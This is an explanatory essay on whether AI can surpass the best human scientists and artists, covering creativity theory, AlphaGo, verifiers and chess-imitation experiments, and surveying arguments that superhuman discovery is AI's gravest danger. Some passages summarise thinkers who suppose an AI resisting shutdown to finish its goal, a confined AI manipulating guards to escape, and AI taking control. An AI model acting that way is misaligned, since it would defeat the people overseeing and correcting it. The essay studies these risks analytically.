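# Whether AI can exceed the best human scientists and artists

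## What it means to exceed the best human work

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to get computers to do the things that minds do. The hope that this would include discovery and art is as old as the field. The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalled in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, from which people often date AI's birth, already named creativity, invention and discovery as key aims. For decades, it was mostly philosophers who debated whether a machine could outdo the best scientists and artists. The question can now be partly judged on evidence, because AI has begun to solve mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. People still dispute whether the same will happen with new theories, laboratory science and art, and how soon.

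The relevant scientific work consists of frontier problems, which the best people in a field have tried and failed to solve. The counterpart in the arts is a work as good as the best ever made. Solving a problem that stayed open because few people cared to attempt it is little evidence of how AI compares with the best scientists. For example, the mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, many of them obscure. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, an early 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, as saying that AI was working through the long tail of these conjectures and solving the easiest.

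### Better than whom, and at what price

"Better than humans" can mean better than the average person, the best individual, the best team, or the best people given the same money and time.

| Contestant | Time | Cost | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adult | one year | $60,000 | 0 |
| Best individual | one year | $200,000 | 4 |
| Team of ten specialists | one year | $2,000,000 | 9 |
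| AI system | one week | $600,000 | 6 |

The AI beats the average adult and the best individual but loses to the team. The best individual does better on cost, at $50,000 a problem against the AI's $100,000. The AI easily wins on a week's work, because even the best mathematician will probably solve nothing in a week. If the price of computing fell by three quarters, the AI would solve the same six problems for $150,000, or $25,000 each, and beat the individual on cost as well, with no change in its ability.

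The word "superhuman" is most useful when it means better than the best individual human at a stated task, under a stated budget of time and money. Falling short of this high standard does not make an AI a failure, since most people cannot meet it either. Seymour Papert, one of the early AI researchers, used to warn both colleagues and sceptics against "the superhuman human fallacy", which Boden explains as judging AI a failure because it cannot match the heights of human intelligence.

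Superintelligence is a much larger claim. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and he counted social skills and wisdom among those fields as well as creativity in science. Brilliance in a single field is therefore not enough. Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) ruled out Deep Blue, the IBM computer that had beaten the world chess champion, because it was good only at chess and not vastly better than the best humans even there. The definition also takes the individual brain as its measure. Companies and the scientific community do things that no single person can, but Bostrom does not count them as superintelligences because they are too loosely integrated to be intellects and do worse than one person in many fields, such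 as real-time conversation.

Bostrom allows that a network of computers might qualify, and notes that software costs almost nothing to copy. This makes it hard to decide whether to compare AI with a human individual or a team. A thousand copies of one system working together could count as a team because there are many of them, or as an individual because they share one design. Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would do research much better than any human and "possibly better even than all humans taken together". If it did surpass all humans together, the choice wouldn't matter, but his definition doesn't require that.

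Smith and Bostrom could agree on every fact about the AI of early 2026 and still disagree about whether it is superintelligent, because they define the word differently. Smith argues in his post that AI is already superintelligent, because it can read a whole scientific literature in minutes, be expert in every subject at once and work without rest. He grants that people remain better at some things, and puts AI's pure reasoning at about the level of a fairly smart human. By Bostrom's definition, those concessions are enough to show that AI is not yet superintelligent.

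People who disagree about whether "AI can do mathematics" often have different versions of the claim in mind. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao writes the claim as a template: before long, some AI tools will manage some research-level tasks in some branches of mathematics, at some cost, under some human supervision, with some rate of success and to some standard of quality. The claim is weak or strong depending on how each "some" is filled in. If even the weak forms were false, Tao says, mathematicians could carry on much as before. The strongest forms would make it very hard to leave the profession's customs unchanged.

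Published results rarely include all the values. Tao complains that companies announce their successes but not their failures, and that they often omit the number of attempts, the human help, the computing power used and how much of the answer was already in the literature. He cites the First Proof project as an exception. Working mathematicians contributed ten research-level problems whose solutions they knew but had never put online, and experts refereed the answers of four AI systems built on models that were public by May 28, 2026. For seven problems, the referees judged at least one answer essentially flawless or in need of only minor revision. The computing cost was tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

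That fills in most of the template, but the values need careful reading. Seven is the number of problems that at least one of four systems solved, not the score of any single system. The contributors had already solved the problems, so the test measured whether AI could do what a working researcher had done, not whether it could do what no researcher had managed.

### Three kinds of creativity

Tao's blanks leave out the kind of thinking a task needs, which is the subject of much of the argument about AI. The usual vocabulary for this comes from Boden (2004), who in *Creativity in a Nutshell* counts an idea or artefact as creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. "New" can mean new to the person who has the idea, or new in history. From the 1970s, a family of programs named BACON used historical data to rediscover Ohm's law and Kepler's third law, among others. These laws were new to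 the programs but already known to scientists, whereas frontier work has to be new in history.

Boden then distinguishes three ways in which new ideas arise.

Combinational creativity means combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Physicists did this when they pictured the atom as a small solar system. Shakespeare did it when he had Macbeth say that sleep knits up "the ravelled sleeve of care." The line compares the way sleep mends a worried mind to the way knitting mends a torn sleeve.

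Exploratory creativity works inside what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own mostly unwritten rules. Her musical example in *Precis of The creative mind* (Boden, 1994) is Bach's *Forty-Eight*, a set of preludes and fugues in which he explored what the system of keys allowed. A chemist who works out new compounds within an accepted theory of molecules is doing something similar. Such work is not second-rate. In Boden's view, it makes up the vast majority of what even highly original scientists and artists do, and Mozart, Crick and Watson spent most of their time on it.

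Transformational creativity changes the rules of a conceptual space, making ideas possible that the old rules excluded. Nineteenth-century chemists thought organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, but this could not explain benzene. August Kekulé proposed that benzene's carbon atoms formed a ring, which opened the field of aromatic chemistry. In music, a tonal piece had to begin and end in its home key. By the late nineteenth century, composers were changing key so often that the home key hardly constrained the rest of the piece, and Arnold Schoenberg proposed dropping it altogether. In *The Types of Creativity*, the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy classes Picasso's cubism as transformational too.

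Boden concedes that the line between exploring and transforming, on which some critics of AI rely a good deal, is not sharp. Any change of rule, however trivial, makes something possible that was not possible before, so someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or deep. The computer scientist Alan Bundy took the point further in a comment on Boden's essay in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). Rugby players who find a new tactic explore the rules of rugby. The board that rewrites the rules transforms them, but it is also exploring a higher space of possible rules for a game that is safe to play and good to watch. If that is right, a machine that can search can in principle transform. Bundy added, however, that a human programmer has usually built the higher space, and so has already done the hard part.

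The third item in Boden's definition, value, raises a different problem. Programs that change their own rules at random and keep the best results have existed for decades, and Boden says it is relatively easy to get them to produce startling pictures. The hard part is telling the program which pictures are good. In her examples from art, a person chooses. In science, as she notes in the National Humanities Center essay, people can often state what they want clearly enough for the program to choose by itself, and biochemists were already designing drug molecules that way.

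### How the systems learn, and what checks them

Most of the AI systems in dispute are language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of human writing. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right continuation more likely. Developers then usually train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

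In 2009, Boden thought combinational creativity was the hardest of her three kinds of creativity for a computer, because no program had anything like an ordinary adult's store of knowledge and associations. Training on large amounts of text gives a language model much of that store, but that doesn't mean it can tell an apt combination from a silly one.

Prediction alone mostly teaches a model to continue the kind of text people have already written. In reinforcement learning, the system tries things, each attempt gets a score, and training adjusts the system towards whatever scored well. Nobody has to show it the right answer, so it can find methods that no person taught it. But the score has to reliably measure success at the task, or the system will learn to raise its score without getting better at the task.

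This is why verifiers are important. A verifier is any procedure that can determine reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right, such as a suite of tests for a piece of software. Mathematics has an unusually strict one in Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Lean rejects a proof if any step does not follow. Tao observes that the correctness of a proof that passes no longer depends on its author's reputation or diligence. Someone still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant, but nobody has a comparable check for a novel or a string quartet.

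### Go and Move 37

The board game Go was the first clear demonstration of what these methods could do at the top of a human discipline. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and there are about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for a computer to check every one. After decades of work, the strongest programs still played at an amateur level.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, looked ahead using a search procedure guided by two neural networks, one that proposed the next move and one that predicted who would win. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's own history of the project, the system first studied thousands of games by human experts, then played thousands more against versions of itself and learned from its mistakes. In October 2015 it beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles,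 in Seoul.

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game helped it win, and Google, DeepMind's owner, estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but said this move changed his mind: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." In the fourth game, Lee played a Move 78 that Google rated equally improbable, and won. The evidence that AlphaGo was superhuman is therefore its score, and later versions' wins against the reigning world champion, rather than the rarity of Move 37. DeepMind's next system, AlphaZero, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, without using human games. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, told MIT Technology Review that he saw "the essence of creativity" in AlphaZero (*How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules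 of game play on its own*, 2019).

The match showed that a machine can do more than repeat what people have shown it. How much more depends partly on how one defines Boden's conceptual space. If the space is the rules of Go, AlphaGo only explored it, because every move it made was legal. If the space is the tradition of how good players play, Move 37 broke a rule of that tradition and players have studied it ever since, which sounds much like transformation.

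Go also offered nearly ideal conditions for a machine. The rules never change, the verifier is perfect because every game ends with a winner, and a computer can play millions of practice games without interacting with the outside world. Google wrote at the time that a machine able to learn the full range of human intellectual tasks was still a long way off. In *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026), DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis credits Move 37 with showing that the techniques for real scientific problems were at hand. But he says in a passage of the essay quoted by MEXC that inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go would be harder. He made a similar point about mathematics in an interview with CMSWire, saying that AI at the level of the most admired scientists would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not merely solve one.

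People disagree about whether AI will surpass humans in other fields as it has in Go. Some expect it to do so in every field, including art and theory, as it gains computing power and better training. Others think it will keep solving the problems people set but won't originate the ideas that lead to new problems. A third group doubts that intelligence is the bottleneck. They expect the pace of progress to depend on how long experiments take and how long institutions take to approve a drug or fund a telescope, however capable AI becomes. Still others hold that a proof is valuable because people come to understand it, or a poem because someone lived through what it describes. On this view, a machine could outperform people in every contest without doing the most important part of the work.

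## Why some hold superhuman discovery to be the gravest long-term danger

Some people care less about whether AI can outdo the best scientists than about what would happen next. They think a machine that makes discoveries better than any person would be more dangerous than anything else AI might do. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI will exceed the best people at frontier problems.
2. Whoever or whatever leads in discovery gains power that others cannot check.
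3. Some discoveries are dangerous, and nobody can withdraw them once someone has made them.
4. So superhuman discovery outweighs the other harms of AI.

Even if AI comes to exceed the best people, calling this the gravest danger requires a comparison with AI's other harms, which the argument's premises don't contain. Defenders of the argument usually make that comparison by size and permanence. Extinction can't be undone, whereas a company can scrap a biased hiring program and compensate the people it turned down. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, before counting anyone who would have been born later. A one-in-a-billion chance means eight. Nobody has a reliable way to tell which probability is closer to the truth, so much of the dispute is over whether this kind of multiplication should settle the question.

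*How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, an essay from the career-advice group 80,000 Hours, reaches a similar ranking by a different argument. It starts from AI replacing human labour in the most valuable fields, which could transform society within decades and bring existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of an equally permanent loss of human power. But the group ranks problems by how pressing they are, which depends on how neglected they are as well as how grave, and it estimates that only a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI. A somewhat smaller danger that nobody was working on could therefore rank above a graver one.

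### From Turing to Bostrom

Alan Turing raised this worry in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine to think for you, then asked what would follow if you could. He expected intellectuals to fear for their jobs, but thought they would be wrong because they would have plenty to do trying to keep up with the machines. He also argued that the machines would not die, that they could improve by talking to each other, and that it would not take them long "to outstrip our feeble powers". At some stage, he said, people should expect them to take control. He didn't explain how better thinking would lead to control, or why the machines would seek it.

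I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, helped explain how machines could far surpass people. Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments, *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), traces the idea to a 1959 paper, but the famous version is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

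Good's argument has a gap, because a machine that can design a better one may find each further improvement harder than the last. If the difficulty grows faster than the designer's ability, progress slows instead of exploding. Forecasters now ask whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on building such a machine early, but according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), he came to suspect decades later that "survival" should read "extinction".

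*Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, an essay the computer scientist and novelist first presented in 1993, uses "Singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intellect, beyond which people could no longer predict events. Vinge wrote that a superhuman machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also doubted that confining it would work for long, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years to devise helpful advice that also led to the prisoner's release. He did not expect laws to prevent the Singularity either. Each advance in automation brings such a large economic, military or even artistic advantage, he argued, that a ban would mostly ensure that someone else got there first.

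Nick Bostrom turned these suggestions into a systematic argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a technological lead large enough to let one project dominate the world. This is the strongest form of the premise about unchecked power, and history offers only limited support for it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for just four years, and it did not take over the world. Bostrom answers that an AI that improved quickly enough could extend a lead of months into one that no rival could close. The premise therefore depends heavily on how fast the leader pulls away, as well as on who leads.

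### An AI with its own ends

The best-known route to disaster is an AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Bostrom gives two reasons to take this risk seriously. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a brilliant AI need not be kind. The second is that very different goals call for similar means. An AI whose only goal was to settle a mathematical conjecture, for example, would have reason to acquire more computers and to prevent anyone from switching it off before it had finished.

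In *ASI existential risk* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) rejects the common reply that nobody will build AI with drives of its own and that people could turn it off if they did. He points out that developers make money from systems that act independently, and that militaries and banks already delegate serious decisions to machines. He adds that a system society relies on is hard to turn off because powerful people come to depend on it, and compares the task to trying to turn off Facebook.

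These replies show why people might build such systems and then struggle to get rid of them, but not that the systems would have goals at odds with human ones. Bostrom's two claims also leave this open, because they explain why bad goals in a very capable AI would be dangerous, not how often training would produce them.

It's also unclear how much of the danger comes from discovery. In the Noahpinion post that calls AI superintelligent already, Noah Smith bets that AI could defeat humans and take control of Earth if it also had permanent autonomy with long-term memory, highly capable robots, and a fully automated supply chain for making more AI. He suggests restricting at least one of these three. His list doesn't include greater scientific genius. But such genius would make a system harder to guard against, because people can prepare only for the moves they can think of. Nielsen asks readers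 to imagine surprises like AlphaGo's Move 37 repeated a trillion times across many areas of life.

### Dangerous knowledge in human hands

Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would confer, whether humans or machines use it, and that the attention to rogue machines is a mistake. People who find a machine rebellion implausible often dismiss the whole subject, he says, while people who believe in one work on keeping AI obedient. But an obedient superintelligence could still help a person do something terrible.

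*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by Bostrom, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made them at home.

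Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious cooperation problems, and people's motives vary widely, with a few people willing to destroy everything. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world economic output for over a decade. Nielsen asks about something rarer, a cheap and easily made "recipe for ruin" that could end humanity or kill more than 90% of it. Bostrom's hypothesis could be true even if no such recipe exists.

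Superintelligence matters here because it could find in years what people would have taken centuries to find, or would never have found. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) illustrates how badly experts can misjudge what nature allows with Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, whose designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The essay also replaces the earlier question of whether the world is vulnerable with that of how vulnerable it is. In 1900, the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, by using a sizeable share of the world's resources. By 2026, in Nielsen's judgement, bioengineering had plausibly made much smaller groups capable of world-changing destruction.

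Nielsen mainly argues that deep understanding is intrinsically dual use, meaning that it serves both helpful and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics led to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also to nuclear weapons. A biologist who learns how to make a treatment less likely to harm patients has usually learned something about how to make it more harmful. He therefore has little faith in safeguards built into AI models. He cites 2023 work in which the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on further training to make an openly released model far more helpful with a dangerous task. He compares making an AI safe to trying to make matches safe for fire. Societies control fire mainly by changing what surrounds the match, with building codes, materials and alarms. By 2014, the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on this.

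Nielsen thinks the best objection is that people have always dealt with new dangers as they arose, and will have superintelligence to help them. He accepts that this will work in the short term, but worries that defence often needs a whole society to act together, which it can do only as fast as its institutions allow, while discovery could speed up a great deal. He compares the problem to fires, which are easier to start than to guard against. The comparison is persuasive for some technologies, but with others the defender may have the advantage. Nielsen admits that his case relies partly on toy models, and that whether deeper understanding does more good than harm is an empirical question about the universe.

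Even without superhuman discovery, an AI could help an incompetent group do great harm with existing knowledge by giving it the skills of an ordinary specialist. Superhuman discovery is needed only for dangers that nobody has found yet, and nobody can estimate how probable those are.

### A world that no longer needs people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower danger that involves no rebellion or weapon. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, buy things and make demands, but also because these systems depend on people. Companies need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and pass on ideas. If AI could fill all these roles more cheaply, these systems would no longer need people and would be under less pressure to serve them.

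States funded by oil revenue offer a partial precedent, because a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues add that losses in one area could speed up losses in another. Companies run by AI might use their wealth to influence politics, and the new laws might then favour those companies. Each step could look reasonable, since a firm or ministry that insisted on slower human decisions would fall behind its rivals.

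One objection is that people would still own the machines and have the vote. If each AI did what its owner wanted, owners could use it to defend their interests, perhaps better than they can now. Kulveit and colleagues think this puts too much weight on formal rights. Rights have lasted partly because the people who held them could strike, refuse to fight or withhold taxes. It is uncertain how far rights would survive without that leverage. Retired people keep their political influence while producing little, but workers have a reason to protect that influence because they expect to retire one day.

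People could lose their influence even if AI never surpassed the best of them or had an original idea. If AI is merely adequate and much cheaper, employers will have reason to replace most workers. Superhuman discovery would hasten the process by making human scientists and inventors unnecessary as well.

### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

*AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (Pimpale, 2026) warned in September that AI might break public-key cryptography by doing better mathematics. Public-key cryptography lets strangers exchange secrets online without first meeting to agree on a key. It relies on problems that are easy in one direction and, as far as anyone knows, extremely hard in the other. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but recovering the primes from the product is far harder. Nobody has proved that such problems must be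 hard.

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had told the US government, and both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards earlier, in the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

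Outsiders therefore have to decide how worried to be without seeing the evidence. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). In December 2026, Bloomingbit relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance uses. Both could be right if the weakness reduces the margin of safety without removing it.

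Anthropic had been much more open about earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published findings on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser (2026) writes in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that the new attack would need quantum computing resources "of astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. The pattern fits a rule of publishing a weakness when nobody can yet use it against a working system, and otherwise telling the defenders first.

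The case supports the premise that nobody can withdraw a discovery. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third group could too, and secrecy will probably only buy time. Once others learn that a weakness exists, they also know that it is worth looking for. Some of the damage may already be beyond repair, because new encryption cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. In the text Tsai quotes, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US codebreaking agency, warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information to read once they can.

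The case is more encouraging on defence, because replacements were ready before the weakness became known. That would not be true of most of the dangers that worry Nielsen. In July, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already choosing new ones. Green made an exception for the possibility that AI would undermine all the hard problems at once. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that readiness now depends more on being able to change algorithms quickly than on trusting any one of them.

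Events behind the scenes are less clear. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported without naming sources that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government they could plausibly break encryption if they put enough computing power into it. He wrote that the administration then asked them to pause the work, partly for fear that China would steal it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, says that Reuters confirmed all three had paused. On 8 December, Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reported that the NSA disputed accounts that it had asked for a pause.

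Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography and co-founded a company that sells encryption products, had already argued against slowing discovery. She supports caution about disclosure, but says slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Whether she is right depends on how adversaries would learn of the weaknesses. A pause would leave them less to steal if they are likely to get the discoveries from American companies, but it would mostly delay the defenders if adversaries are likely to find the same mathematics themselves.

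If VandeHei's report is accurate, a few companies briefly stood to gain a power that almost nobody else knew about. Although nothing in the mathematics required it, they told the government, which then became one of the checks on them.

### What others put first

Many critics think present harms should come first. In 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and colleagues answered an open letter calling for a pause in AI development by pointing to current harms: exploited workers, the taking of data, a flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. These harms have identifiable victims and responsible companies, whereas talk of a future superintelligence can make the companies look impressive and distract from what they are doing now. This is a strong argument about where to direct effort today, but a weaker one about which long-term dangers are gravest, because a possible harm can be larger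 than a certain one. Nielsen points out that early scientists disagreed about climate change because they trusted different toy models, and that settling the matter took decades of better models and observation. That history is also a reason to be suspicious of today's confident estimates of AI risk.

Other writers fear people with AI more than AI itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse. A leader could also build hidden loyalties into systems that others trusted. The premise about unchecked power applies to people as much as to machines, so anyone who accepts it should take this danger seriously. The two camps conflict mainly over remedies. Bostrom's paper considers very extensive surveillance and stronger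 global government as ways to stop a lone person from causing mass destruction, and a tyrant would want the same tools. Nielsen wants surveillance limited by its technical design rather than by trust in whoever runs it, and he admits that nobody yet knows how to build this in general.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that intelligence does not automatically bring power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. Humans became powerful through tools and institutions, with much the same brains as their ancestors. Useful inventions also spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and people can withhold access and authority from an AI at each stage. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put more effort into making society resilient than into keeping the technology in few hands.

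The cryptography case partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. The mathematical finding did not by itself give anyone control of anything, and institutions began to respond before any known attack. But harmful uses may spread faster than helpful ones because they need nobody's permission. An attacker can break into a hospital's records without reorganising the hospital. The 80,000 Hours essay adds that AI would have a better chance of gaining resources once companies and governments had put it in important jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that this is a reason to be careful about which jobs to give it. The disagreement is then largely about whether competition will leave people free to be careful.

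Others think the greatest loss would come even if nothing went wrong. If machines did all the best science and art, people might stop learning the skills and lose a source of purpose that comfort cannot replace. Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, saying that AI was an entity that could not be defeated. But Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues (2023) studied 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, and found that professionals made better decisions and more novel moves after superhuman Go programs arrived.

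Go may be a poor guide, because people play games for the sake of playing, while a laboratory can stop paying human researchers once a machine gets the results. People could still choose to support human science and art for their own sake, as they support chess, if they kept the wealth and authority to do so. If they also lost the skill to judge what the machines were doing, they would begin to lose influence as well as purpose, in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe.

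### A proposed cap on superhuman ability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. Their proposal goes further than Good's hope for a docile machine because it would require evidence of control before any increase in ability beyond the limit.

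OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure for a limit. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity comes from the same quantity as pretraining loss, which developers already track, and it gives companies a single number to compare on the same text.

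Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That push could defeat the purpose of the limit, because a company that had reached it could make its model much better at solving problems by rewarding successful attempts, without improving its score on predicting text.

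Perplexity is also a poor guide to how an AI compares with people. Buck Shlegeris, Fabien Roger and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than humans at predicting the next piece of text, years before any model was making important discoveries. A cap based on perplexity could still slow the growth of AI ability, but someone would have to find out separately which score corresponds to which dangerous skill.

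Even with a perfect measure, AI below the cap could still replace workers or help people misuse existing knowledge. Vinge's objection about competition also applies to every company and country outside the agreement. The reported pause in cryptography required only three American companies to stop one kind of research, while a general cap would have to restrain every serious competitor, including those in China, across nearly everything that makes their products valuable.

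## The case that AI will surpass the best people in every field

People who expect AI to surpass the best humans in every field think it can exceed the experts who supplied its training data. A system might average out the experts' mistakes, search for answers and check them, learn from its own attempts, or combine more knowledge at greater speed than any person could. But language models learn from what people have written, so one might expect them to end up about as good as the people who wrote it. Sanjeev Arora, a computer scientist at Princeton, discussed this doubt in Harvard CMSA's *2026 Ding Shum Lecture*.

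Some sceptics believe that AI cannot surpass the best people in every field because Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms a computer could list will settle every question of arithmetic. Arora replies, as Skuse reports in *When the Stochastic Parrot Spoke for Itself… and Flew Away*, that such theorems only show that a machine cannot prove everything. People have not proved everything either, and a superhuman mathematician only has to prove more than they have.

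### Averaging out errors

Suppose eleven chess players each choose between two moves, and each picks the better one 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority picks the better move about 92% of the time, far more often than any of them does alone. That figure is the sum of the chances that exactly six, seven, eight, nine, ten or eleven of them are right (13.2 + 22.0 + 25.7 + 20.0 + 9.3 + 2.0%).

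Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Transcendence* that this kind of vote can happen within a model without anyone arranging it. They trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on game records from the free chess site Lichess. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and another up to 1500. The models learned only to predict the next character of the game record, without being given the rules, a view of the board or a reward for winning. The researchers then rated each model over 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, counting a game as lost if the model failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

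The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a low temperature. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely option. In a position where 40% of players would make the good move and 30% would make each of two blunders, a model at a temperature of 1 copies these proportions and blunders 60% of the time. The usual formula raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.1, the model makes the good move about 90% of the time. At 0.001, the lowest setting in the experiment, it practically always makes the most popular move.

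Zhang and colleagues proved that, unless the temperature is lowered, a model in their simplified setting cannot beat its best teacher. It plays like an average of its teachers, and an average cannot exceed the highest score in it. Most of the gain from lowering the temperature came in a few positions. Weak players often play sensibly until one blunder decides the game. Different players blunder in different ways, so favoring the moves most of them would choose removes many of the blunders.

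The model that had learned from players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. The researchers found less variety in those players' moves, which probably left less for voting to correct. Voting also fails when the voters share an error. Suppose all eleven players fall for the same trap in a fifth of positions and are each right 87.5% of the time in the rest. Each still averages 70%, but the majority can't be right more than 80% of the time, no matter how many similar players are added. If each player is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

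Shared errors are a concern with AI because there are few leading models. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, that the three or four models good at mathematics vary much less in their approaches than human mathematicians do and tend to solve the same problems. DeBardeleben (2026) adds in *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* that agreement among several models cannot establish that an idea is sound when they share training data and ways of failing.

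The level of play in the chess experiment was also far below that of the best humans, since Lichess gives every new player a rating of 1500. The experiment shows that an imitator can beat the people it imitates, but Zhang and colleagues warn that it is not evidence that a model could find solutions beyond a human expert. A vote can only select an option that some of the voters already favour, and on a frontier problem perhaps none of them favour the right one.

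### Search with a verifier

A system that is almost always wrong can still solve a problem if something can recognise the rare success. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that 4,000 attempts all fail is 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 1.8%, so the model succeeds at least once about 98% of the time. Voting would not help because only about four of the answers would be right, and an answer picked at random would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being correct. A verifier such as Lean can reject the wrong answers without anyone reading them.

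However, brute repetition soon becomes impractical. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success, 4,000 attempts would produce a success only 0.4% of the time. A better search builds on partial successes.

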